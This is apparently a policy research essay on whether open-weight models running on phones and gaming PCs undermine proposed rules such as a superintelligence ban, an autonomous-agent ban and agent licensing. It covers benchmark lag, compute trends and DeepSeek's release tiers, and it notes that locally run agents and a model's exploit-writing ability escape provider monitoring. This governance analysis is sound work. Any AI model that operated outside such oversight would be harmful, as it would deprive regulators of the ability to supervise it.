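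Benjamin and Lawrence re-ran Li's code for *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* and found that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, and that Li's estimates of the size of closed models were far too high. But the finding that recall hasn't improved held in every check they made. They also consider the densing law paper "very suspect", without explaining why, and point out that Li has refuted the law only for factual recall.

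This limit restricts agents less than it restricts chatbots. An agent with a search tool can look up a founding year, and Li agrees that procedural skills such as reasoning and following instructions do fit into ever smaller models. But a phone agent without a connection can't search the web, and any agent needs some background knowledge to notice that a search result is wrong.

A rough check against Google's scores for newer models suggests that progress has been somewhat slower than the law predicts, but still very fast. Gemma 4 E4B, released about 13 months after Gemma 3 27B, slightly beat it on MMLU Pro. At that rate, the size needed for a given score halves every five months if only E4B's effective parameters count, or every seven months if all of them do. E2B's result on τ²-bench, which reasoning helped, implies a halving time of at most about four to five months.

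Some of the improvement in small models comes from longer training. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used thousands of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best score developers can reach with a given amount of training compute. On four of six benchmarks, limits estimated from earlier models still held for later ones. The limit kept rising only in mathematics. Small models can therefore improve quickly without much progress per unit of compute, if developers train them for longer. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, training data per active parameter in open-weight models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022.

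If training data for small models kept growing 3.1-fold each year, rules based on training compute would eventually cover them. The 4-billion-parameter model in the previous section took 8.6 × 10²³ operations to train. At that growth rate, a model of its size would pass 10²⁵ operations in a little over two years.

However, Epoch AI also estimates, from an analysis of frontier models, that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take 8.6 × 10²³ in about 16 months. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the stable limits that Zhang and colleagues found, although the two analyses use different models and tests. A cautious regulator would have to assume the faster rate and keep lowering the threshold.

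### From the frontier to personal devices

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single top gaming graphics card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, could run open models that matched the world's best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The estimate uses two tests of knowledge and reasoning, an index, and a ranking based on people's votes, none of which measures long agent tasks. Epoch AI warned that the real lag might be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to optimize them for particular benchmarks.

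Epoch AI doesn't appear to have updated this figure in 2026. Its newer estimates cover the best open-weight models of any size, most of which need a server. It estimates that these models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, and by six to seven months in cybersecurity. Models that run on consumer hardware must trail by at least as much.

Public benchmarks probably make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the gap at 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, which developers can't train for. Qwen4-35B-A3B is also far behind on FrontierCode 2.0, which suggests a long lag for demanding work.

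Phones are further behind, but there is hardly any evidence of how far. Tunguz, an investor who writes about technology, counts 23 months between the release of GPT-4o and that of Gemma 4 E4B, a phone model with the same HumanEval score. HumanEval is a single test of writing short programs, so the matching score doesn't show that a phone can replace GPT-4o in general.

Osman predicts that by late 2027 one RTX 5090 graphics card will run a model as capable as GLM 5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters. Epoch AI's figures make this plausible, at least for benchmark scores. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, the next version, could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. If that ability reached gaming computers, attackers could use it without a provider noticing.

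### Existing copies and future releases

A rule can do little about models already on devices, but it can still affect new releases. On τ²-bench, about a year of new releases added some 50 points for laptop-sized models. Better harnesses for existing weights usually add only 2 to 10 points, though they add much more where the old harness was poor.

Stopping new releases wouldn't prevent people from copying models that are already out. The licences for Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 let anyone share them, so the number of devices with a model could keep growing for years while the models stayed the same.

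Such rules wouldn't completely stop new small models either. People could use the large open-weight models that are already public to generate training data for small ones. Fine-tuning an existing small model on that data is cheap. Training a 4-billion-parameter model from scratch would take about 100 days on 1,000 good graphics cards, and a government could detect a project of that size much more easily than a download.

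The existing stock also influences what developers are willing to release next, as DeepSeek's policy illustrates. DeepSeek tests each model it plans to release for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area, it compares the model with others that already exist:

| Level | The new model's ability in that area | Condition for releasing the weights |
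|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety tests |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Further risk analysis and approval by an internal committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Committee approval and proof of a sufficient safety margin |

Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, adds that the committee has at least seven members, including managers, lawyers, and safety and product staff, and can bring in outside experts.

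Comparing a new model with those people can already download makes sense, because a model that adds nothing to them does little additional harm. But every strong release by any company then raises the threshold for stricter review of the next one. A phone-class model will almost always be at L1, since much larger open-weight models exist, so its developer could keep improving it for years without triggering that review. A government that wanted to limit the flow of models to phones would need a fixed standard, or one for models that run on personal devices.

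Delay weakens such rules, because each model released in the meantime permanently adds to the stock. Releases aren't slowing, either. Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B the day after DeepSeek published its policy.

### What the stock means for three regimes

| Regime | On-device stock today | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | Irrelevant | Small models that can do serious AI research |
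| General ban on autonomous agents | Serious gap | Phones and laptops that block unapproved agents |
| Licensing of agent deployment | Nuisance | Local agents that do long tasks as well as licensed ones |

**A ban on superintelligence.** No model on a phone or laptop comes close to superintelligence, and running many copies doesn't change this. Training a much stronger model would still require a large cluster of chips, which regulators could watch even if millions of people had Gemma on their phones. The models already on devices would be a problem only if the law were too broad, as the precursor ban in Sanders and Casar's bill might be.

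Future releases could eventually matter more, especially if the compute needed for a dangerous system keeps falling.

The stock of models already on devices leaves a serious gap in a general ban on autonomous agents, because running one takes only a model file that millions of people may already have and a page of code. The police couldn't find most violations without searching private devices. The ban would still have a large effect, since it would close down hosted agents, which are far more capable. It would leave the public with weak agents that nobody supervises, and the people most willing to break the law would have the best ones.

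Each year of delay would widen the gap. If such a ban took effect in December 2027 and developers kept releasing models until then, Epoch AI's lag implies that models running on a good gaming computer would match the best hosted models of December 2026 to June 2027 on standard benchmarks. The agents outside the ban would then score about as well on those benchmarks as the agents that worry its supporters now.

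**Licensing of agent deployment.** A licence applies to whoever offers or operates an agent, so it works best on companies, which have customers, bank accounts and a reputation to lose. Most companies would comply even if they could run an unlicensed model on their office computers. Banks and other online services could also accept only licensed agents for important actions, which would make unlicensed agents less useful even if regulators never found them.

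Cost gives people little reason to avoid licensed agents. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, so a hosted agent that can do what a laptop can will usually be cheap. Some people would still run unlicensed agents for privacy or to avoid restrictions. A regulator can tolerate this unlicensed use while local agents fail at most long tasks, much as tax authorities tolerate small cash jobs. But if a laptop could run a whole business's customer service without supervision, unlicensed use would become common enough to undercut companies that follow the rules.
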